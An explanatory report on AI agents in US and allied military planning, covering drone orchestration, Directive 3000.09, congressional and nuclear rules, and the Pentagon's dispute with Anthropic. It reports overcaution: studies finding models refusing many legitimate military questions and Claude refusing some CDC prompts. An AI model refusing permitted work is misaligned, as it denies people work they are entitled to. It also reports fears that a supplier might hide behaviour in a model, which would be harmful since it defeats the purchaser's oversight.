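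Both jobs are advisory and come long before anyone fires. That gives people time to find errors, although a mistaken campaign plan can affect thousands of later decisions about where to send troops and which targets to hit first. The Pacific command tried some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, when the project was still at an early stage. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes how the Army is separately experimenting with COA-GPT, software that helps soldiers plan courses of action. Neither trial shows that a commander has used a plan made with either tool in a real operation.

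### Plain-language orders to drones

Software for controlling groups of drones comes closer to taking action. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", which would let one person direct many uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. The software is meant to translate a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into instructions that machines can execute, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Most drones now need at least one trained operator each.

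Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) gives example orders from the guidance for companies. One tells five craft to line up in a particular formation, so the software decides little beyond how each one gets there. Another tells vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait for further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software has to judge what counts as a threat and whether one has crossed the line, but the order doesn't specify what to do if one has. A human subordinate would work that out from earlier orders and training, and the software would need some equivalent.

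Here a person approves an intention before the details are worked out, and the software turns it into movements and adapts them as new information arrives. If every change of course needed approval, one operator could not manage a large group. An approval step just before a weapon fires would still be possible, but it would depend on a working connection.

Under the guidance, the software must cope with intermittent links and may eventually have to run with no outside connection. It must also show operators a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles are doing on their own, to prevent "false assumptions of control". This is sensible because an operator who wrongly believes that a drone will wait for permission may give it a much looser order.

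Accounts of a related Pentagon test differ on how the targets were chosen. On 8 January, a lead drone and three explosive drones attacked three simulated tanks in seconds. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Perhaps the lead drone only located tanks that the operator had already chosen. If it chose them itself, the test went beyond what the Pentagon now promises for Agent Network.

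Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays a later Pentagon announcement, dated 19 November, that it had advanced the prize project after bringing companies together to develop and demonstrate their software. The project is past the planning stage, but the announcement is far from evidence that troops use the software in combat.

### Ukraine, China and Brazil

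Ukraine's Delta, a command-and-control system already in wartime use like Maven, helps forces identify and engage targets on the ground and in the air. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed in March 2026 that targeting models within Delta were being trained on real battlefield data. Ukraine may therefore have better training data than armies at peace. But Fedorov's statement doesn't show where Ukrainian officers must approve an attack, or whether Delta contains agents. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group Delta with systems that support decisions.

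President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has also reported that Ukrainian forces captured a position using only drones and ground robots. That is a striking change in who faces enemy fire, but it may change little about who makes the decisions, because people could have steered every machine from a shelter.

China has reportedly tested an AI commander in simulation, but there is little good public evidence about what it decided or how well it performed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Chinese experiments with strategic and tactical decision support but don't go into detail. Researchers can safely give an AI full command of a simulated army because its mistakes won't kill anyone. Such an experiment may show what interests China's researchers, but it doesn't show that China's generals would let an AI command real units.

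Some American officers believe that rivals intend to go further. Ross Coffman, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. His example was a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically. Such a weapon would remove a person from the last step of an attack, but it would not plan operations as an agent could. Coffman offered no evidence that any of these countries has put an agent in charge of forces.

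A Brazilian proposal keeps agents in an advisory role. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, describe a coordinating agent that splits up an officer's request and passes the parts to specialised agents, each with limited data and tools. A human must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems before it takes effect. Agents may suggest countermeasures, but the design excludes autonomous execution of "kinetic or offensive actions".

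The proposal also sets agents' permissions by type of work. Administrative agents have the most freedom to search non-sensitive records, but they may produce only reports and analyses. An agent that reserved fuel and assigned drivers for a convoy would break this rule. At the operational level, agents may propose courses of action for a commander to approve. Agents using live sensor data from a ship or a unit may only raise alerts and make suggestions.

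Even this cautious design gives agents considerable influence. They can rank targets by criteria commanders have set, estimate how serious a threat is and alert officers to changes without being asked. Braga and colleagues try to limit the risk by requiring each recommendation to come with evidence that an officer can trace to its sources. The architecture is still a concept. The team proposes testing a prototype in a simulated exercise to measure how often officers overrule the agents and how long each approval takes.

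## Rules that reserve decisions for people

The main US rule on autonomous weapons requires that people be able to exercise judgment over the use of force. But it is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can waive or rewrite it. It also covers only weapons, not software that plans campaigns or ranks targets for officers. Congress has worked on firmer rules, and other governments use similar language in policies and political statements. The law of war binds armed forces whatever tools they use, but very little binding law deals specifically with AI in targeting or command.

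### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a ship that an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and attack radar transmitters since the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

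The directive doesn't ban either kind. It sets out which weapons need an extra review, but Lawfare describes a widespread misperception, inside and outside the department, that it prohibits some of them. A Pentagon official seems to have made a similar mistake in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, by claiming that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't require this, and its definition of an autonomous weapon describes a machine that doesn't wait for approval. The official may have been describing current practice. Just Security found no reports that the US has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no direct Pentagon statement that it hasn't.

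The Pentagon normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first and its acquisition chief for the second. They must verify that the design leaves room for human judgment and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its operators intend, or will stop or ask for instructions if it can't. Lawyers must also review the weapon. Before troops receive it, the officials also need tests under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it doesn't work as intended.

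A weapon that has passed review needs another if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the old approval no longer fits. This could matter a lot for agents because their developers often replace the underlying model, but officials have to judge for themselves which changes are substantial enough to require another review.

Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

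- semi-autonomous weapons
- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only equipment and an operator supervises them
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The defensive exemption makes sense for a ship facing a salvo of missiles, because waiting for approval could mean losing the ship. Exempt weapons still need testing and a design that allows human judgment. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for any other weapon. That weapon must still be tested, but the waiver removes an important check on whether the testing was done properly.

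It is hard to tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders don't know how often officials reject a weapon or waive its review. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials said that AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are broader than the directive, so the finding doesn't show that any weapon skipped a required review. But the directive relies on the department's AI principles for part of its own standard, so teams that are lax about the guidelines probably don't always follow the directive strictly either.

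The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding by two thirds for the office that oversees realistic testing, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

### What counts as "appropriate"

The directive's glossary defines "operator", "fielding" and "state transition matrix", but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". An officer who studies one target for an hour and an officer who approves fifty in a minute could both claim that their level of judgment was appropriate, and an investigator would find little in the text to help decide between them. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the 2023 revision for leaving key terms ambiguous and keeping the waiver.

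The US government replies that the vagueness is deliberate. It told the UN in 2016 that the right level of human judgment depends on a weapon's operating environment. Just Security adds that it also depends on the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon could fail. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while staff planning an air strike may have three days. A Pentagon rule requiring a person to approve every shot would leave the ship exposed, while a single rule loose enough for the ship would be far too weak for the air strike.

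This is a good argument against a single fixed standard, but the Pentagon could still set different minimums for different situations, as it already does in part by exempting defensive weapons. For instance, it could specify what an officer must see before approving a planned strike, or how many targets one person may approve at a time. Such minimums would be crude, and some would turn out to be wrong, but an official could at least check whether a unit had met them.

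The term "specific target group" causes a similar problem. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one, but a particular model of tank does not. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, so the drones search for them one by one. If the operator's original choice still covers each tank, the swarm is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Otherwise, the swarm has begun to select its own targets.

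A weapon can also change category without being re-engineered. Anduril markets its Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission, as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval, but whether they comply may depend on a software setting and on orders in the field, which the public can't easily observe.

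### Whether the directive covers planning agents

The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system, so it does not apply to most of what agents do now. It does not cover the Army's network-defence agents or the reconnaissance drone that the convoy agent sent to look at a bridge.

Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement. Even if he is right, the directive would oddly cover an autonomous drone that bombed a city's power station but not an agent that cut off the city's electricity by breaking into a control system.

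Whether the directive covers planning and data-fusion agents depends on what counts as a weapon system. The directive uses the definition in the Pentagon's dictionary, which includes the weapon and the related equipment needed to use it, and so could cover targeting software. It also lists jobs that software may do in a semi-autonomous weapon, such as identifying potential targets, pointing them out to operators and prioritizing the targets that operators have selected. Software built into a weapon is therefore covered, but it is much less clear that software serving a whole headquarters is part of any weapon. The table gives the most natural reading of the text, though a Pentagon lawyer might dispute that reading in the middle two cases.

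| What the agent does | Does the directive cover it? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules fuel convoys or drafts a campaign plan | No, because it is not a weapon system | No |
| Combines sensor reports and ranks targets for an officer to choose from | Probably not, unless it is part of a particular weapon | No |
| Sends an approved fire order to a crew | Possibly, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
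| Selects targets and directs weapons that attack without further approval | Yes, if officials treat the agent and the weapons as one system | Yes, unless exempt or waived |

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the last kind of agent already meets the directive's test, because the test depends on who selects and engages the target, not on what the system is made of. But it acknowledges that people still apply the term to drones and munitions, and recommends that the Pentagon change the definition to include software explicitly. Just Security finds it unclear where agents that plan and carry out several steps would fall.

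The reaction to a proposal in Congress also suggests that the directive doesn't cover planning software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports a House committee plan to extend the directive to such systems. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change", which it would hardly be if the directive already covered them. Agent Network, as the Pentagon describes it, is therefore probably outside the directive too, so the three senior officials wouldn't have to review it.

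There is a reasonable case for exempting such agents from senior review, because reviewing every planning tool would take up a great deal of officials' time and a person can still reject a bad plan. But Clark points out that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. An AI may consider the same factors, but it is very hard to see how it reached its answer. If an agent replaces most of those planners and one officer approves the result, a person still makes the decision, but it gets far less human scrutiny.

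### The June 2026 memorandum and the new doctrine

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to its policy. The Pentagon may have issued a new version without announcing it, and some of the current rules may be secret because the memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

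The White House memorandum says the update should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which it defines as a succession of individuals. By that definition, an agent can't hold a place in the chain. All AI systems must also be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. This is closer to having a person on the loop than in it. The memorandum neither mentions human judgment nor tells the Pentagon to drop the phrase.

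Critics fear that the update will weaken the rules. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the department was considering, and told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision would make it easier to kill and to go to war. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, is less worried because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. His point is strongest for weapons that might malfunction and hit their own side, and weaker for an agent that works reliably but leaves people with little to decide, since a military in a hurry may not see that as a fault.

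The Pentagon has also revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance that teaches staff how to choose and attack targets. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the new doctrine describes humans as initiating actions now and AI as initiating them in future, under human control. Life.ru, a Russian site that receives government funding, summarized Bloomberg's report under the headline *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), which claims that the Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets. The summary itself describes only a more important role for AI.

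"Under human control" could mean that an officer is in the loop or only on the loop. If it means on the loop, the doctrine would extend that arrangement to targeting in general, whereas the directive exempts it from senior review mainly for defence against incoming attacks. Doctrine is internal guidance and doesn't override the directive, so the Pentagon would still have to review an autonomous weapon that worked this way. However, an agent that starts the search for a target and prepares the strike, but leaves the last step to a person, might never trigger that review.

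### The defence bill

Congress could turn some of these policies into binding law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as Liang explains, adds more specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and set up a central record of failures and near misses.

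The record of target selection could be the most useful of these for agents, because an investigator could find out what an agent had searched before proposing a target. But a system can easily record its searches without recording the sources it ignored.

NOTUS reports that, beyond its rules on weapons, the Senate draft would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the process incorporates appropriate human judgment. It points out that the draft doesn't describe what that judgment would look like, so the draft would write the directive's main ambiguity into law. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons.

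The House Armed Services Committee's draft, which it approved on 5 June, would instead tell the Pentagon to update the directive itself, with fewer specific requirements. But the draft describes more clearly which systems the new guidelines would cover. They would apply to AI that helps to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including software for planning operations, developing targets and matching them with weapons. That would bring many of the agents in the middle rows of the table under some kind of rule, though officials would still decide what the rule required.

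Supporters of oversight disagree about how much should be law. Horowitz thinks Congress could usefully legislate that people make the decision to use force. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in mission planning "begs for legislative oversight", but he worries that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improves. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, expects any policy to be outdated within six months. These concerns are a reason for a statute to set general duties, such as keeping records and reporting failures, and to leave technical limits to a directive the Pentagon can revise quickly.

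In early December, Congress had not decided whether the proposals would become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, based on the Senate committee's bill and the version the House passed on 22 July. The announcement doesn't describe the AI provisions. The text, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill, so nothing in it yet bound the Pentagon. Negotiators often drop or soften committee proposals, so the June drafts show what each committee wanted but not what Congress will enact.

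### Nuclear launch decisions

Governments have been clearest about nuclear weapons, but most of their commitments are weaker than they sound. The fiscal 2025 defence act includes a statement of policy, rather than a detailed prohibition, that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Internal guidance that accompanied President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security went further. It barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance". It also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems, which may restore the ban. There is no sign that the White House wants AI to launch nuclear weapons, and the 2025 act still applies. But a president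 can easily remove an internal rule, even one that few people oppose.

The Senate committee's draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed a similar ban in 2023. The draft's ban is narrower than the 2024 guidance because it covers the decision but not the information used to make it. If an AI warning system wrongly reported an attack, a president who launched in response would still have made the decision personally. The draft also leaves out a ban on AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

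The US and China have made only political statements. When they met in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement includes no means of verification and doesn't cover AI in early warning or in conventional war.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had made a much broader agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. China's account was more general and called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (December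 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The phrase doesn't specify what kind of control or over which decisions. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but without a text neither government can easily hold the other to the agreement. Even if they put his version in writing, a person who only reads a screen could count as "involved".

### The UN talks and other countries

Outside the US, governments have mostly argued about which words should describe the human role. For more than a decade, countries have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. A group of government experts has been drafting a text that calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The wording combines the American preference for "judgment" with other countries' preference for "control".

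| Rule or text | How it describes the human role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Internal policy |
| US Senate committee's draft | The same phrase, plus "ultimate human responsibility" | Proposed law |
| UK Joint Service Publication 936 | "appropriate human oversight" | Internal policy |
| NATO principles on AI | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Political statement |
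| Statement by 42 countries at the UN, September 2025 | "meaningful human control" | Political statement |
| UN expert group's draft | "context-appropriate human judgment and control" | Draft text, not binding |

"Control" seems to demand more than "judgment". An officer could exercise judgment by deciding to launch a drone that then finds its own target, but could less plausibly claim to control what it hits. Just Security calls "meaningful" and "appropriate" equally ambiguous, so countries that dislike the American phrase and choose "meaningful" instead still have its main problem, which is that the adjective needs interpretation.

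The UN secretary-general wanted a binding treaty on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. By the summer of that year, Just Security reported modest progress but no agreement on the main goals, partly because countries disagreed on how to define the weapons. The expert group works by consensus, so a few countries can hold up an agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes growing support among governments and campaign groups for regulation or a ban. But a treaty on weapons would probably not cover planning agents, for the same reason Directive 3000.09 doesn't.

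The REAIM summits on responsible military AI have a wider scope, covering AI across military work. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about sixty countries, including the US but not China, endorsed a document that called for appropriate human involvement and for human control over decisions on nuclear use. Support was weaker at the next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its principles, which affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Neither the US nor China endorsed them. These are political statements, so signing would not have forced either country to change a weapon or an agent. Their refusal suggests that the two leading military AI powers were unwilling to make even a non-binding promise in that form.

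British policy covers planning agents more clearly than American policy does. Joint Service Publication 936, an internal directive from November 2024, applies to AI across defence, so a British team that built an agent to rank targets would have to follow it even if nobody called the agent a weapon system. In its wider policy, the Ministry of Defence promises "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. Like the US, Britain leaves officials to work out how much involvement that requires.

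The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes Australia's position at the UN as permissive in form and notes that Australia did not join the 42 countries calling for meaningful human control. Australia has instead told the UN that control comes from a series of safeguards, from design and legal review to training and rules of engagement. This means no single approval has to catch every mistake, but it can also make responsibility harder to assign, because the people at each stage may assume that someone at another stage has done the checking.

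## Limits set by AI companies

A company that supplies an AI model to an armed force can limit its use by writing restrictions into the contract or by training the model to refuse certain requests. In 2026 contractual limits led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Trained refusals have drawn less attention, apart from a claim, based on a misreading of a study, that leading models reject about 98% of military commands.

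The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how training and safeguards limit Claude in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains every version to follow human values and intentions. The commercial version also has safeguards that watch for harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, instead has a system that only records a risk score for each prompt and can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores.

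Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Judge Rita Lin called this policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

### The Pentagon's demand

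US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and for most of that time the two bans caused no trouble. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans.

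Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the bans in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. This is largely an engineering judgment, which could change with a better model. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law didn't anticipate, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. That argument is mostly about what the law should forbid, on which an AI company has no special expertise. Anthropic's objections were never purely technical, since it also told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

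On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to reconcile treating Claude as too dangerous to use with treating it as essential.

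Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that current technology could not support some uses safely and reliably. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and within days the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

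In a four-page memo giving the Pentagon's reasons, Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law", that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Even so, a commander would have good reason to dislike a rule if getting an exception meant phoning a supplier.

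### The court rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, according to the company's court brief (Anthropic, 2026), and the company challenged the designations in two courts. On 26 March, Lin, in California, temporarily blocked one designation along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

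According to MeriTalk, the two decisions together barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts but let it work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work. These restrictions were much narrower than the ban Hegseth had announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers had retreated from that ban by telling the California court that contractors could use Claude for other customers.

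On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before approving it. The government's lawyers then stopped relying on the risk of a remote shutdown and argued instead that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a future version. Lin doubted that officials believed this, partly because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal.

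Michael soon announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Lin's ruling supported his claim, since it didn't cover the designation before the D.C. Circuit. That court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work.

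The two courts applied different laws and judged the Pentagon's fear of sabotage differently. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model and found none. The appeals court thought the fear was reasonable enough to justify excluding the company. On that view, if a supplier openly insists on a contractual limit, the Pentagon has some reason to worry that the supplier will also train that limit into the model.

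Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November, so Anthropic entered December still excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under one law, despite having won a judgment under the other. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

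Even a complete victory in court would not force the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms. The courts may protect a company from punishment for insisting on a limit, but Lin stressed that the department is free to choose its AI vendors.

### OpenAI's and Google's terms

The Pentagon soon had other suppliers, including OpenAI, which announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater", though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge. A safety layer that blocks prohibited requests could be a stronger limit than Anthropic's contractual bans, but only if the Pentagon can't switch it off.

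On 1 May, the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, that allow "lawful operational use". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a separate Google agreement allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". That agreement reportedly includes language that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control, but gives Google no power to veto lawful government decisions.

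Google's language covers nearly the same two subjects as Anthropic's bans, but it seems to be more a statement of what the parties think should happen than an enforceable restriction. To enforce a restriction, someone other than the user must be able to detect a breach and then stop or penalize it. If Pentagon lawyers decide that the supervision of a weapon is "appropriate", Google apparently can't overrule them. The wording is also close to the Pentagon's own policy on human judgment, so it probably adds little to what the department already requires.

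Anthropic's bans were firmer because they prohibited certain uses instead of describing how the Pentagon should supervise them. A clear breach would presumably have given the company grounds to end the contract. But Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so it would have needed a leak or a cooperative official to learn of one. The bans therefore depended heavily on the Pentagon keeping its word.

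The phrase "any lawful use" adds little protection, because little binding law covers AI in targeting and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Fudan University also points out that the Pentagon weakens each supplier's influence by using several at once. A company that insists on stricter terms may lose the work, as Anthropic did.

These terms would do little to keep agents out of the earlier steps of an attack. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would not cover an agent that ranks targets for an officer. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an interface that helps the parts of the Maven Smart System work together but does not directly recommend targets. The Pentagon could use Claude this way during the war with Iran without breaking either ban.

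### How often models refuse military requests

Trained refusals work even when nobody at the company is monitoring use, but they are hard to limit to harmful requests. A health official may have good reasons to ask about a dangerous disease, but the question can look like one from somebody who wants to spread it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency thought the company had acted maliciously or carelessly.

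According to Washington Technology's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war*, leading models reject military commands "some 98 percent of the time". The figure refers to a study by FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. All of them work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells a military agent called WarClaw, and one, Tyler Saltsman, founded the company. EdgeRunner therefore profits if the armed forces conclude that ordinary models are too reluctant to help them.

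FitzGerald and colleagues asked US Army veterans to write 221 realistic questions that soldiers might commonly ask but that an AI model might treat as unsafe. The team put the questions to 31 public models. Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second AI model classified the reply as a refusal on grounds of safety or policy, an evasive answer, or a statement that the tested model lacked the information. The team counted blank replies separately because they probably came from filters outside the model. The table shows some of the results.

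| Model | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI GPT 5.2 | 95.2% | 4.2% |
| Google Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 42.4% |
| Anthropic Claude 4.5 Opus | 45.1% | 39.2% |
| xAI Grok 4 | 45.1% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 66.7% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 96.7% | 3.0% |

The 98% figure is for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the model that refused most often. The median public model refused about 65% of the questions. EdgeRunner's own 20B model, which builds on an open OpenAI model, refused nearly as many as Amazon's, so training a model on military material doesn't by itself remove the refusals.

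Even the 65% rate is weak evidence of how often soldiers meet a refusal in ordinary work, because the veterans chose questions likely to provoke one. The study also tested questions, not the "commands" that Washington Technology described. A model that won't explain a terrorist tactic might still carry out an order to move fuel. FitzGerald and colleagues keep the veterans' questions private for security reasons, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the refusals were unreasonable.

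By contrast, no model refused more than 1.7% of the questions in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tested how accurately models answer questions on subjects such as rules of engagement and the handling of detainees. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini refused about 95% of the veterans' questions but scored 94% for accuracy on ARMOR 2025. Refusal evidently depends far more on the choice of questions than on whether the subject is military.

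Both studies date from the first half of 2026, so they don't show how models released since then behave. The results show no clear trend from older to newer models. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused more of the veterans' questions than the earlier GPT 4.1, and Amazon's newer Lite model refused more than its predecessor, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused slightly fewer than Gemini 2.5 Flash. FitzGerald and colleagues tested publicly available models, but a company can train a government version to refuse less. A buyer would need to test the exact version it plans to use on the tasks it plans to assign.

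### Who should set the limits

The best argument for company limits is that the maker often knows where a model is unreliable. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failures. A company sees a model's failures throughout training and hears about problems from many customers. The Pentagon tests models itself but may not know which weaknesses to look for.

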